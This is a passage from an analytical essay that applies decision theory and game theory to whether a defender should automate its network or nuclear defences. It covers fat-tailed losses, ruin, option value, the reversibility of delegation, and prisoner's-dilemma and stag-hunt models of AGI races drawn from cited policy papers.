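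That low figure also assumes that a mistaken launch does limited harm. By their formula, a ratio of 6 is enough only if a mistaken launch would kill no more than about 85,000 people. If it led to a war that killed 100 million, the required ratio would be about 7,400, above the 1,000 they considered difficult to achieve. Knowing the size of the incoming attack is therefore not enough if nobody can limit the harm from a mistaken launch.

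Their time periods also don't match. They used an annual chance of attack, 8.8%, so the false-alarm probability should be annual too. By Marsh's count, NORAD had about one serious false alarm a year, which gives a likelihood ratio below 2. Launching on one type of sensor would then fail the test even for the limited attack. Marsh estimates that two types of sensor would falsely confirm an attack about once in 19,500 years. Launching when both detect an attack would then pass even when a mistake could kill 100 million, but only if common causes of failure are as rare as she assumed. The result for limited attacks therefore supports launch under attack more strongly than launch on warning.

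### When both losses have fat tails

The distribution of war deaths suggests that losses from attacks can have fat tails as well. Suppose an attack does at least 100 units of damage under human approval, a fault does at least 1,000 under full automation, and both losses have a tail exponent of 0.5. The expected loss is then infinite under human approval, and also under full automation whenever *q* is above zero, so expected value can't rank the two.

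With a cap of one billion on both kinds of loss, the average attack does about 316,000 units of damage and the average fault one million, so full automation is better when *q* is below about 6%. Raising the shared cap hardly changes this threshold, because both averages grow at the same rate. But if the cap on attacks is ten times the cap on faults, the threshold rises to about 17%, and if it is a tenth, the threshold falls to about 2%. If the exponents differ even slightly, the option exposed to the fatter tail eventually becomes worse as the shared cap rises, so a difference too small to detect in the records could determine which option is better.

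Minimax regret can't rank the options either until the defender caps the losses. Maximin no longer favours human approval, because the worst loss is unlimited under every option. Even if the defender caps the total loss at the value of everything the network supports, the options tie under maximin, because an attack on a faulty system could reach that cap whatever the defender chooses.

A rule that limits the chance of losing more than a set amount still works, because it doesn't use the average. The chance of losing more than a million units in a year is 0.2% under human approval and about 0.03% under full automation with a *q* of 1%, so this rule selects full automation. It still doesn't account for the size of the catastrophe.

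In robust decision-making, the defender would vary the exponents and caps and look for options that work well across the range. A limit built into the system is more useful here than an assumed one. Suppose the original attack losses apply, and the system shuts itself down before any fault can do more than 10,000 units of harm. Even at an exponent of 0.5, the average harm is then about 5,300, and full automation breaks even with human approval at about 1 in 300. Backups similarly limit the losses from a slow response to an attack.

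### Estimating losses that have never happened

When the records don't include the worst losses, a defender has to estimate them another way. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for estimating catastrophic risks from advanced AI. One group writes a detailed story of a possible catastrophe. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely it is in a given period and how much damage it would do. The organisers combine these estimates with evidence from real events, publish the result and start on another story.

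American terrorism insurance already includes part of this process. The government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb on a particular street corner in Atlanta. It specified the amount of explosive, the amount of radioactive caesium and the wind direction. No such attack has happened, but an insurer can look up which buildings and workers it covers in the area.

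Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the writers and underwriters apart so that how frightening a story is does not determine the probability assigned to it. The underwriters can accept that an event would be terrible and still judge it extremely unlikely. A story may also show where someone could have interrupted the chain of events, so it can be useful even if the estimates are poor.

A defender could commission stories about both attacks and faults. Suppose underwriters estimated that one type of failure in an automated defence had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year and would cause a loss of 50,000 units. That would add 5 units a year to the expected loss from full automation, and two such types of failure would be enough to make limited automation the better choice.

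The method has important limits when tails are fat. Carpenter and colleagues assume in their mathematical model that the average loss from a catastrophe is finite, which is in dispute when the exponent may be 1 or less. They also assume that the underwriters' errors average out to zero, which nobody can check for events that have never occurred. The total covers only the catastrophes that someone has imagined, so at a low exponent most of the expected loss could come from catastrophes it leaves out.

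## Irreversible losses and irreversible delegation

A defender who loses 10,000 units and recovers over ten years is better off than one who loses the same amount and ceases to exist, but the worked example counts the two losses equally. It also covers only one year, so it leaves out irreversible delegation, in which a defender automates its defence, discovers that the system is dangerous and can no longer withdraw it.

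A defender can guard against irreversible losses by taking fewer risks, and against irreversible delegation by waiting or by keeping the means to withdraw.

### The argument from ruin

Suppose an automated system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of destroying everything it protects. If that yearly risk stays the same, the chance that it does so within 50 years is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 4.9%. The chance reaches 50% after about 693 years and keeps rising towards certainty.

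Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, base a strict form of precaution on how tiny risks of ruin accumulate. Someone who accepts such a risk once and survives has the same reason to accept it again, and if they keep doing so, they will eventually be ruined.

Expected loss is also a less useful guide for a party that may not survive its worst year. When *q* is 1 in 1,000, full automation has an expected loss of about 12 units a year. An insurer covering thousands of independent networks would pay out roughly that much per network each year. A single defender would instead have many good years and perhaps one terrible one, and if it did not survive that year, it would have no later years in which to recover the loss.

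Taleb and colleagues also argue that permanent harm is infinite, so even a tiny probability of it outweighs any finite benefit. They apply this only to *systemic* ruin, such as human extinction, which spreads through a whole system. They would leave small-scale nuclear power to ordinary cost-benefit analysis because its accidents stay local, but they want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can spread uncontrollably.

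By that test, a hospital could use cost-benefit analysis to decide whether to automate its network defence, but a state could not use it to decide whether to automate a nuclear launch. A security program that runs on millions of networks is harder to classify. The CrowdStrike outage spread widely, but most of the machines recovered. Taleb and colleagues recommend barriers that stop harm from spreading, and staged updates are one such barrier.

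### Objections to the argument

Ruin is certain in the long run only if the yearly risk doesn't shrink fast enough. If the risk starts at 1 in 1,000 and halves every year as engineers fix faults, the total never exceeds about 0.2%. Over 50 years, a constant yearly risk of one in a million adds up to only 0.005%, and a defender who wants to keep the total below 1% needs a yearly risk below about 1 in 5,000. Taleb and colleagues say people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable, but this ignores how much such risks differ in size.

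The claim of infinite harm also assumes that the future would otherwise be endless. If other dangers already bring a 1 in 1,000 chance of destruction each year, the expected future is about 1,000 years long. A new one-off risk of 1 in 10,000 then shortens it by a tenth of a year on average, or about five weeks, which is a serious but finite loss. Expected-value calculations can therefore include ruin if they count the value of the years that would have followed. If a fault would deprive the defender of 50 more years worth 1,000 units each, the loss is 50,000 units, and the break-even point between full and limited automation falls from about 1 in 1,300 to 1 in 6,600.

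The most important objection for a defender is that defeat by an adversary can also be final. Suppose the yearly chance of final defeat is 2 in 1,000 under human approval, and full automation removes that risk but adds a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a ruinous fault. Over 50 years, the chance of ruin is 9.5% under human approval and 4.9% under full automation, so the argument from ruin favours automating. Treating both losses as infinite doesn't help the defender choose, because both options then have an infinite expected loss.

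Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, raise a similar objection about AI. They accept the argument from infinite harm in theory but doubt that governments can use it to decide what to do. If democracies restricted AI research, authoritarian states would almost certainly continue it, and powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic.

Taleb and colleagues discuss a defence that might itself cause the worst loss, the use of genetically modified crops to prevent famine. They compare the claim that the world needs these crops to urging poor people to play Russian roulette for money. They argue that there are simpler ways to reduce hunger, such as burning less corn as fuel, and that adding a new technology to counter a threat often creates new dangers.

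This is a good reply when a simpler remedy exists. For a network defender, that remedy may be backups or limited automation. The reply is weaker when the threat is an adversary, who doesn't go away when the defender stops taking risks. Taleb and colleagues themselves remark that nobody gives up an army because there hasn't been a war recently.

### What makes a harm irreversible

Every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of someone who plays tennis instead of working and never gets the afternoon back. Permanence alone doesn't justify special precautions. Losing a wisdom tooth, for example, is permanent but rarely calls for them.

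Sunstein thinks environmentalists who worry about irreversible harm have two separate ideas in mind. One is that some things are unique. When a species of tiger dies out, people don't regard any sum of money as its equivalent, even if they would pay only a limited amount to save it. The worked example measures every loss in the same units, so it doesn't capture the difference in kind between a mistaken missile launch that kills an aircrew and an outage that stops a business for a week. No particular precaution follows from recognising that difference.

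The other idea is that it can be worth paying to keep a choice open until more is known. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) calls this buying an "option" to prevent the harm later. But he also stresses that every course of action may cause irreversible losses. A country that cuts its use of fossil fuels to limit climate change cannot recover the money it spends on new equipment, and it may come to depend on nuclear power, which also has irreversible dangers.

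### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out the economics of such choices, and Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. As Sunstein describes their example, an authority must decide whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to logging. If it preserves the forest, it can still allow logging later, but it cannot restore an ancient forest once it is logged. If the authority expects to learn more about what the forest is worth, preservation has an extra value that a simple comparison of expected benefits leaves out.

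Economists call this extra value *quasi-option value*, or often just *option value*. In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Quasi-option value doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so even someone who cares only about expected value should count it.

A two-year version of the worked example shows how large it can be. Suppose *q* has a 90% chance of being 1 in 10,000 and a 10% chance of being 1 in 100, and a year of testing reveals which. The chance of an attack is 20% each year, and the defender's only options are human approval and full automation. Human approval has an expected loss of 20 a year. Full automation has an expected loss of 3.0 a year if *q* is low and 102.2 if it is high.

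| Plan | Loss if *q* is 1 in 10,000 | Loss if *q* is 1 in 100 | Expected loss over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval for both years | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Automate for good | 6.0 | 204.4 | 25.8 |
| Test for a year, then choose | 23.0 | 40.0 | 24.7 |
| Automate while testing, withdraw if *q* is high | 6.0 | 122.2 | 17.6 |

If automation is permanent, the defender should wait a year, since 24.7 is less than 25.8. If the defender can withdraw, it should automate at once, even though the system and the threat are the same.

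A defender who looked only at the coming year would choose full automation, because its expected loss that year is 12.9 units, compared with 20 for human approval. Waiting therefore adds 7.1 units of expected loss in the first year. But it also avoids a 10% chance of spending the second year with a bad system, which would be 82.2 units worse than human approval. Avoiding that risk lowers expected loss by 8.2 units, so waiting is better by 1.1 units overall.

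Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the same rule for businesses, which should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of delay exceeds the value of the information gained by waiting. A longer commitment strengthens the case for waiting. If the defender would be stuck with the system for ten years instead of two, a year's delay still loses 7.1 units, but the information is worth about 74.

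Comparing the last two rows of the table shows that being able to withdraw is also worth 7.1 units. The defender could spend up to that much on keeping analysts employed and practising the manual procedures. If limited automation were available, it would be better still to use it during the year of testing and then move to full automation only if *q* proved low. That plan has an expected loss of 13.4.

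### When waiting or withdrawing fails

These results depend on learning something useful from the test. Waiting is better than automating permanently only if the test catches at least 86% of bad systems, but catching 10% is enough if the commitment to automate lasts ten years.

The defender would learn very little from watching the system in service, because even a system with a *q* of 1 in 100 usually gets through a year without a fault. After one quiet year, the chance that the system is bad falls only from 10% to 9.9%. The power to withdraw would then save less than 0.1 units over the two years. The figure of 17.6 requires a real test that runs alongside the system.

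Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Automation may be different, because it may be that only live operation can reveal *q*, perhaps through a record of near misses. In that case, a defender who waits a year learns nothing and has an expected loss of 32.9 over the two years. Automating permanently is then better than waiting, and a trial on a small part of the network may be better than either.

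The case for waiting also requires that waiting not cause a permanent loss. In the example, waiting is better by only 1.1 units, so an extra chance of about 1 in 8,800 of permanently losing 10,000 units during the year of human approval would cancel the advantage. A race with an adversary can make waiting risky enough to do this.

Arrow and Fisher's result is most reliable for all-or-nothing choices like this one. When people choose how much to invest, uncertainty isn't always a reason to hold back. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails for people who are very unwilling to accept a worse outcome now for a better one later.

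The defender must also be able to withdraw in practice. An off switch is of little use if the analysts have left, if other software depends on the automated defence, or if an attack is under way when the switch is needed. In the two-year case, automating at once is better than waiting if the defender has at least a 14% chance of being able to withdraw. Over ten years, that chance must be at least 90%, because failing to withdraw means many more years with a dangerous system.

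Withdrawing a delegation does not undo a fault that has already happened. If a fault would end the defender's existence, at a loss of 50,000, automating at once has an expected loss of about 65 over the two years, even with a perfect ability to withdraw. Waiting has an expected loss of about 28. The defender should therefore test before delegating when a single fault could be final, even if the delegation is easy to reverse.

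### "Radical optionality" for governments

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should keep their choices open while they don't know what advanced AI will be able to do. They think there is a real possibility that, within ten years, AI will change society as much as the industrial revolution did. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but quickly build the ability to regulate well, including by collecting reports from AI developers, protecting whistleblowers and testing models.

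Bullock (2026) presents the strategy as an alternative both to leaving AI to the market and to banning systems until developers prove them safe. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described it as a "third way" in his newsletter, *Import AI 456* (2026).

Winter and Bullock's argument depends on the premises that governments often find it difficult to change a regulatory system once they have adopted it, and that hiring experts and setting up secure testing takes years. They illustrate the danger of early rules with SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Winter and Bullock prefer definitions that a regulator can update, and rules that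 take effect only when a specified trigger occurs.

A defender could similarly train staff, keep detailed logs and rehearse both manual and automated responses before deciding how far to automate. This preparation would be useful whether *q* turned out to be high or low.

Winter and Bullock think governments should spend an almost unlimited amount on such preparation, even if a given measure has a 95% chance of being a waste of money. That follows only if the stakes are as large as they assume and the preparation makes a good response more likely. In the two-year case, the power to withdraw is worth at most 7.1 units.

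The power to regulate later is also worth less if people have come to depend on the technology. A government with expert staff and full legal authority might still be unable to order hospitals to switch off an automated defence, because no hospital could run its network without it. To keep that option open, hospitals would have to maintain a manual alternative, which costs more than sending reports to a regulator.

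### Applying the four rules over two years

Expected value can handle irreversibility without a new principle, but the defender has to compare plans covering several years instead of options for a single year. The defender then needs a probability for each possible test result, a probability of being able to withdraw later, and a finite value for a final loss.

Minimax regret gives a different answer in the two-year case if the defender treats the two values of *q* as the possible states and uses the expected losses in the table. The largest regret is 17.0 for testing first, 34.0 for human approval throughout, 82.2 for automating with the power to withdraw, and 164.4 for automating permanently. The defender therefore tests first even if withdrawal is possible, because the rule does not use the 90% probability that the system is good. In the original form of minimax regret, where a fault is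 itself a state, full automation still has a regret of 10,000 unless the test rules out faults entirely.

Maximin has the same difficulty. Even after a good test, a fault could still occur in the second year, so the defender keeps human approval for both years and has no reason to test. A precautionary rule meant to be temporary needs a standard of evidence for lifting the restriction. A limit of 1 in 1,000 on the yearly chance of a fault would work here. Before testing, the average *q* is about 1 in 920, so the rule forbids automation in the first year. It allows automation in the second year if the test shows that *q* is 1 in 10,000. The rule must also cover final defeat by an adversary, which is the other way the defender can be ruined.

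In robust decision-making, an acceptable loss of 25 a year sets a limit of 50 over two years. Testing first and keeping human approval throughout both meet that limit for both values of *q*, but testing first does better if *q* is low. Automating with the power to withdraw exceeds the limit if *q* is high.

Analysts have to add futures in which withdrawal proves impossible and futures in which waiting causes a permanent loss. Suppose human approval also carried a 1 in 500 chance each year of permanently losing 10,000 units. If *q* were 1 in 100, no plan in the table would then meet the limit, and the defender would need another option, such as backups that make a successful attack survivable.

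## When the adversary reacts to the choice

So far we have assumed that the defender's choice does not affect the chance of an attack. But a real rival may notice an automated defence and attack less, attack sooner or automate too.

Comparing options one state at a time can mislead when the adversary reacts to the choice. Suppose a warning notice on a login page costs 1 unit a year and does nothing against an intruder who ignores it. The defender is 1 unit worse off with the notice whether or not an attack comes, so minimax regret, maximin and expected value with a fixed chance of attack all reject it. But if the notice lowers the chance of an attack from 20% to 15%, it reduces expected attack losses by 5 units a year for a defender who relies on human approval. To count that benefit, the defender has to use a different chance of attack for each option, or treat the adversary's possible plans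 (such as "automate only if the defender does") as states of the world.

### Deterrence, provocation and imitation

Deterrence adds little to the case for full automation in the worked example. If automating halved the chance of an attack, to 10%, the chance of a fault, *q*, at which full automation breaks even with human approval would rise from 1 in 557 to about 1 in 527. The gain is small because a working automated defence already stops most of the damage.

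Provocation can matter much more, because a rival that expects to lose its chance to attack may strike before the new system is ready. Writing about AI in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller similarly argues that leaders who fear a rival is about to gain a disarming first strike may attack to prevent it, even if no such capability is possible. If automating adds a 1% chance of a pre-emptive strike that does 1,000 units of damage, the break-even point falls to about 1 in 1,250. If the added chance is above 1.8%, human approval has the lower expected loss even if the automated system never fails.

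The rival may also copy the defender and automate. Suppose the rival's system has the same *q*, and each of its faults does the defender 5,000 units of harm, perhaps because it mistakes ordinary traffic for an attack and retaliates. Full automation then has an expected loss of 2 + 15,018*q* and breaks even with human approval when *q* is about 1 in 834. But if the rival would have automated anyway, its faults add 5,000*q* to the loss from every option, and the break-even point returns to 1 in 557.

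In between, the defender should count only the change its own choice makes to the rival's chance of automating. If that chance is 60% when the defender keeps human approval and 90% when the defender automates, the difference is 30 percentage points and the break-even point is about 1 in 640.

Limited automation could also prompt the rival to automate. If the rival automated fully in response, the break-even point between limited automation and human approval would fall from about 17% to about 1 in 490. Limited automation's wide margin therefore depends on the rival being able to see that the defender's system can take only small actions.

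### The case for matching an automated rival

The argument for matching a rival is strongest when the rival has already automated. Its faults then endanger the defender under every option, so holding back gives up protection without removing that danger. The rival may also attack faster. If this again doubles the loss from an attack under human approval, full automation breaks even with human approval at about 1 in 264, and the defender can accept a system twice as likely to fail as before. (Limited automation would still be better than full automation at that failure rate.)

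Some supporters of matching think a side that falls behind may never catch up. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a lead of months in AI could be permanent, and that a treaty would be unstable because either side could easily break out of it. A defender who has automated also has something to give up in a later agreement.

These arguments assume that the rival has already decided what to do. If each side assumes this about the other, both may automate even though each would have held back if the other had.

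### Danzig's objection

In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the US Navy, argues that technological superiority is not the same as security, though he accepts that the American military has strong reasons to seek it. Deterrence discourages deliberate attacks but does not prevent accidents. New technologies also spread quickly to other countries, whose safety standards may be lower, and their accidents with computer viruses, pathogens or AI could harm Americans. He therefore expects the pursuit of superiority to increase the risk of losing control.

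In the worked example, full automation breaks even with human approval at 1 in 834. If the rival copies the defender's system but runs it so carelessly that it fails ten times as often, the break-even point falls to about 1 in 3,300.

Danzig does not think human approval solves the problem. He told Breaking Defense (*Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI*, 2018) that error matters as much as malevolence, and warned that by the time a decision reaches the human operator, it is probably too late. This weakens the case for human approval as well as for automation, since the example assumes that people catch every fault.

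His remedies are to design systems that fail less harmfully, plan for accidents and work with opponents on shared controls and accident reporting. Helping an opponent can make sense even if it will automate regardless. Its faults then don't affect the comparison between the defender's options, but they still harm the defender. At a *q* of 1 in 1,000, they cause the defender a loss of 5 units a year, so advice that halved the opponent's failure rate would reduce that loss by 2.5 units a year, provided it did not lead the opponent to automate more.

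Danzig objects to treating a lead over rivals as a substitute for control. Foreign Affairs (2019) published a related warning that belief in an AI race would lead every country to rush out unsafe systems. Danzig does not oppose competing, and ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* reports his more recent complaint that the Pentagon's rigid structure leads it to give too little weight to cyber operations and AI.

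### Two defenders watching each other

Suppose two identical defenders choose between human approval and full automation. As before, each side's faults cause the other 5,000 units of harm, and a defender using human approval loses twice as much in an attack if its rival is automated. Each defender's best choice then depends on *q* and on what the other does.

| Chance of a fault, *q* | Best reply to human approval | Best reply to full automation | Result |
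|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 835 | Automate | Automate | Both automate and both are better off |
| 1 in 835 to 1 in 557 | Automate | Automate | Both automate and both are worse off |
| 1 in 557 to 1 in 264 | Human approval | Automate | Each does what it expects the other to do |
| Above 1 in 264 | Human approval | Human approval | Neither automates |

The second row is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Whatever the other does, each side does better by automating, yet both would prefer that neither did. At a *q* of 1 in 700, each loses 23.5 units a year when both automate and 20 when neither does. A promise to hold back is hard to believe, because a side that broke it while the other kept it would lose only 16.3.

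The third row is a *stag hunt*, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. At a *q* of 1 in 400, a side that automates while the other holds back loses 27 units instead of 20, so neither has a reason to break an agreement to hold back. But if either expects the other to automate, it will automate too, and both lose 39.6. Each side therefore needs to reassure the other, which is easier than getting it to act against its own interest.

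If the cautious choice is limited automation, and limited automation does not speed up the other side's attacks, the same pattern appears at lower failure rates. The game is a prisoner's dilemma at failure rates between about 1 in 1,970 and 1 in 1,310, and a stag hunt between about 1 in 1,310 and 1 in 640.

### Models of the race to AGI

Most recent models of this kind concern the race to build AGI, where the feared failure is losing control of the system. In an early one, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, several teams race, and each can gain speed by taking fewer precautions. The first to finish wins, but the fewer precautions it took, the more likely a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. More teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger. So can knowing more about each other's abilities, because a team that knows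 it is slightly behind can cut just enough safety to get ahead. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) notes that this model leaves out what motivates the players to invest.

One set of invented figures makes the later models easier to compare. Suppose AGI is worth 10 units to whoever builds it first and has a 20% chance of causing a disaster in which each side loses 100 units.

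Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, asks when one of two rivals will deploy AGI first. Let *V* be the value of AGI, *s* the chance that it is safe, *D* each side's loss from a disaster and *I* the price of deploying. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

leader: *sV* − (1 − *s*)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − *s*)*D*.

The disaster term is the same for the leader and the follower, so it cancels, and each side prefers to lead whenever *sV* exceeds *I*. When *I* is 1, the leader expects −13 and the follower −20. Leading is better than following once AGI is worth more than 1.25, but deploying has a positive expected value only above 26.25. Tan calls the gap between these values the "suicide region". If the disaster cost each side 1,000 instead of 100, the lower threshold would stay at 1.25 and the upper one would rise to about 251.

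Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't strike first expects to survive. Its payoff from waiting is zero, so the loss from war doesn't cancel out when it compares striking with waiting, and a worse war makes a first strike less attractive.

The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that the rival deploys now, with the same 20% chance of disaster. The follower's −20 is the payoff in that case. If both waited, they would avoid the danger for the time being, and in Tan's model more time for safety research makes AGI safer. He treats the rival's acceleration as the default once a race has begun and leaves the option value of waiting to later work, so his claim that the fear of pre-emption overrides that value is partly an assumption.

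He also considers a side that thinks it is more careful than its rival. If it puts its own chance of safe deployment at 80% and the rival's at 70%, going first appears to reduce its expected loss from disaster by 10 units, so it would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing. The more such a side fears a disaster, the more it wants to go first. Both sides can believe they are the more careful one, though at most one of them can be right.

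Tan proposes penalising an unsafe leader and sharing the prize. In his model, removing the incentive to deploy too early requires either a penalty of twice *D*, which he admits nobody could post for a global disaster, or, with the figures used here, giving the follower about 49% of the prize. Smaller penalties or shares help less. For example, a 25% share raises the lower threshold only from 1.25 to 2.5.

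*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, more goes into speed and the conditional risk of disaster rises. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that this happens because a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

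In this model, though, if one firm can credibly commit to going slowly, the others respond by slowing down too, and all may be better off. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but they make it safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many. A cap on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a market with few firms.

Abraham and colleagues, at RAND, model two countries that each choose between careful and accelerated development. One or the other is certain to build AGI, and if either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss. Suppose a careful country has a 20% chance of beating one that accelerates, and a 50% chance when both are careful. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of winning a prize worth 10 from 50% to 80%, a gain of 3 units. If the shared loss is below 3, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 3, careful development by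 both is stable, but so is acceleration by both. The expected loss in the example is 20% of 100, or 20, so these two countries could cooperate under the same figures that make Tan's rivals race.

They also model a race of many rounds, in which countries earn something from ordinary AI before AGI arrives. Suppose the shared cost is only 1. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, careful development is still stable if it earns at least 0.22 units a round more than breaking away would. If the chance is 50%, that advantage has to be at least 2 units, so cooperation is harder to sustain when both sides expect AGI soon.

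A second RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. Adding possible pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse, but shared risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

A philosophy teacher argues on the forum LessWrong, in the 2026 essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, that people use the term too readily. If neither side builds AGI, both get zero. A side that builds alone gains the prize if the system is safe and suffers the disaster if it isn't. Building alone is worse than a joint pause when the chance of disaster exceeds

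prize ÷ (prize + disaster).

With a prize of 10 and a disaster of 100, the threshold is about 9%. At a 20% chance of disaster, a side that builds alone has an expected payoff of −12, so the game is a stag hunt and an agreement to pause could hold. The harm from losing the race doesn't affect the threshold, because neither side loses if both pause.

This is a good answer to the claim that no country could ever want to keep such an agreement, but it is not evidence that countries will reach one, because in a stag hunt a side that expects its rival to build still builds. The threshold also depends on what each government believes. If one side puts the chance of disaster at 2%, it will build whatever the other does, and the more worried side then has reason to build too.

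Verification is the main practical obstacle. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AI because the technology's military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart. Inspectors would need access to economic as well as military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies enforce standards, such as distinct hardware, that make military systems recognisable.

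The models differ less over who suffers from a failure than over what would happen if everyone held back.

| Model | Who bears a failure | If everyone holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | Every team | Somebody still builds AGI, more safely |
| Tan | Both sides equally | Not compared, since the rival is assumed to be racing |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Every firm, including those that stay out | AGI arrives later and more safely |
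| Abraham and colleagues | Both countries equally | AGI still arrives, without the shared cost |
| *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* | Both sides equally | Nobody builds AGI |

An automated network defence differs from AGI as all of these models describe it. In Tan's model the first deployment ends the game, so the two sides face the danger from only one system. Two automated defences run side by side, and each adds its own faults. Even if every fault made both sides lose 10,000 units, a defender facing an automated rival would halve its expected loss from faults by not automating, so Tan's cancellation does not apply to network defence.

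### Evidence that would tell the models apart

A race between countries or companies can have several explanations, so the race alone does not show which one is right. Tan considers his model consistent with the acceleration of American and Chinese AI development in 2024 and 2025, while experts were warning of disaster. A stag hunt in which neither side trusts the other would look the same, as would a race between leaders who think the danger is small.

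A better test is how the rival responds after one side visibly slows down. In a prisoner's dilemma the rival keeps going, while in a stag hunt, or in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, it should slow down too. The side that slowed first would have to prove it, and an observer would have to rule out other causes of a slowdown, such as a shortage of chips. A network defender could check whether rivals widened their systems' permissions after it widened its own, or whether they had already budgeted for the change.

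Records of past failures would show whether faults mostly harm the owner or others. If they mostly harm the owner, each side already has a reason to be careful. Liability or an agreement is more useful when faults mostly harm others, because each side then has too little reason to be careful.

It would also help to know how long a lead lasts. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection, doubts that AGI would let a country safely disarm or invade a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, coming second is less disastrous than Tan assumes. But beliefs about the advantage may matter as much as the facts. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive American response. The exercises can't show how another government would react.

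More openness would help test the models, but it could also change the race. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that a faster, more transparent race could be safer than a long period of guessing about rivals' abilities. Miles Brundage thinks speed leads people to cut corners. Tan expects monitoring to calm a race while both sides know AGI is far off, then to cause a sprint when one of them gets close.

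### What each rule can take from game theory

When *q* is 1 in 400, the two defenders are in the stag hunt. The table gives one side's expected loss for each of three plans the other side might follow.

| Rival's plan | Human approval | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back whatever the defender does | 20 | 27.0 |
| Automate whatever the defender does | 52.5 | 39.6 |
| Copy the defender | 20 | 39.6 |

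A defender using expected value needs a probability for each of the rival's plans. If copying is impossible, human approval is the better choice when the rival has at least a 65% chance of holding back. The defender can use game theory to find which expectations are consistent with each other, but not which of the two stable outcomes the rival expects. Using expected value also doesn't prevent two careful defenders from reaching an outcome that both dislike.

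Under minimax regret, the choice depends on which of these plans the defender lists. If the defender lists only the first two, the largest regret is 12.9 for human approval and 7.0 for full automation, so the defender automates. If the defender also lists a rival that copies, the largest regret of full automation rises to 19.6, so the defender keeps human approval.

A defender who applies maximin to the expected losses in the table will choose full automation, because the worst case is a rival that automates regardless. If the defender instead treats faults as states of the world, human approval has the smaller worst loss, 5,200 compared with 15,200 for full automation. Choosing by the worst case makes most sense against an opponent who gains whatever the defender loses. Here faults hurt both sides, so the rule can lead a defender to dismiss an agreement that the rival also wants.

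A precautionary threshold of 1,000 units rules out every option if the rival might automate whatever the defender does, because a single fault in the rival's system would cause the defender a loss of 5,000 units. The defender could count only the losses that its own choice adds, but it must then decide whether to include losses from the rival's faults if its choice prompted the rival to automate.

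A rigid rule has one advantage in a game, which is that a rival can rely on it. At a *q* of 1 in 400, a public and binding commitment to human approval gives the rival a reason to hold back, and the defender loses 20 units instead of 39.6. At 1 in 700, the same commitment would be a mistake, because the rival would automate anyway and the defender would lose about 47 units, compared with 23.5 if both automated.

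Analysts using robust decision-making can include the rival's plans among the futures they test. They can also look for measures that make losing a race less harmful, as Frelinger and Mueller do for AGI. But a rival can study a published plan and choose the future in which that plan fails. An adaptive plan can discourage this by having the defender keep requiring human approval only while the rival does. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, such a plan can support cooperation if the two sides expect to deal with each other for years and can detect cheating. A mistaken report that the rival has automated would lead both sides to automate, so the plan should require good evidence and include a way back to human approval.
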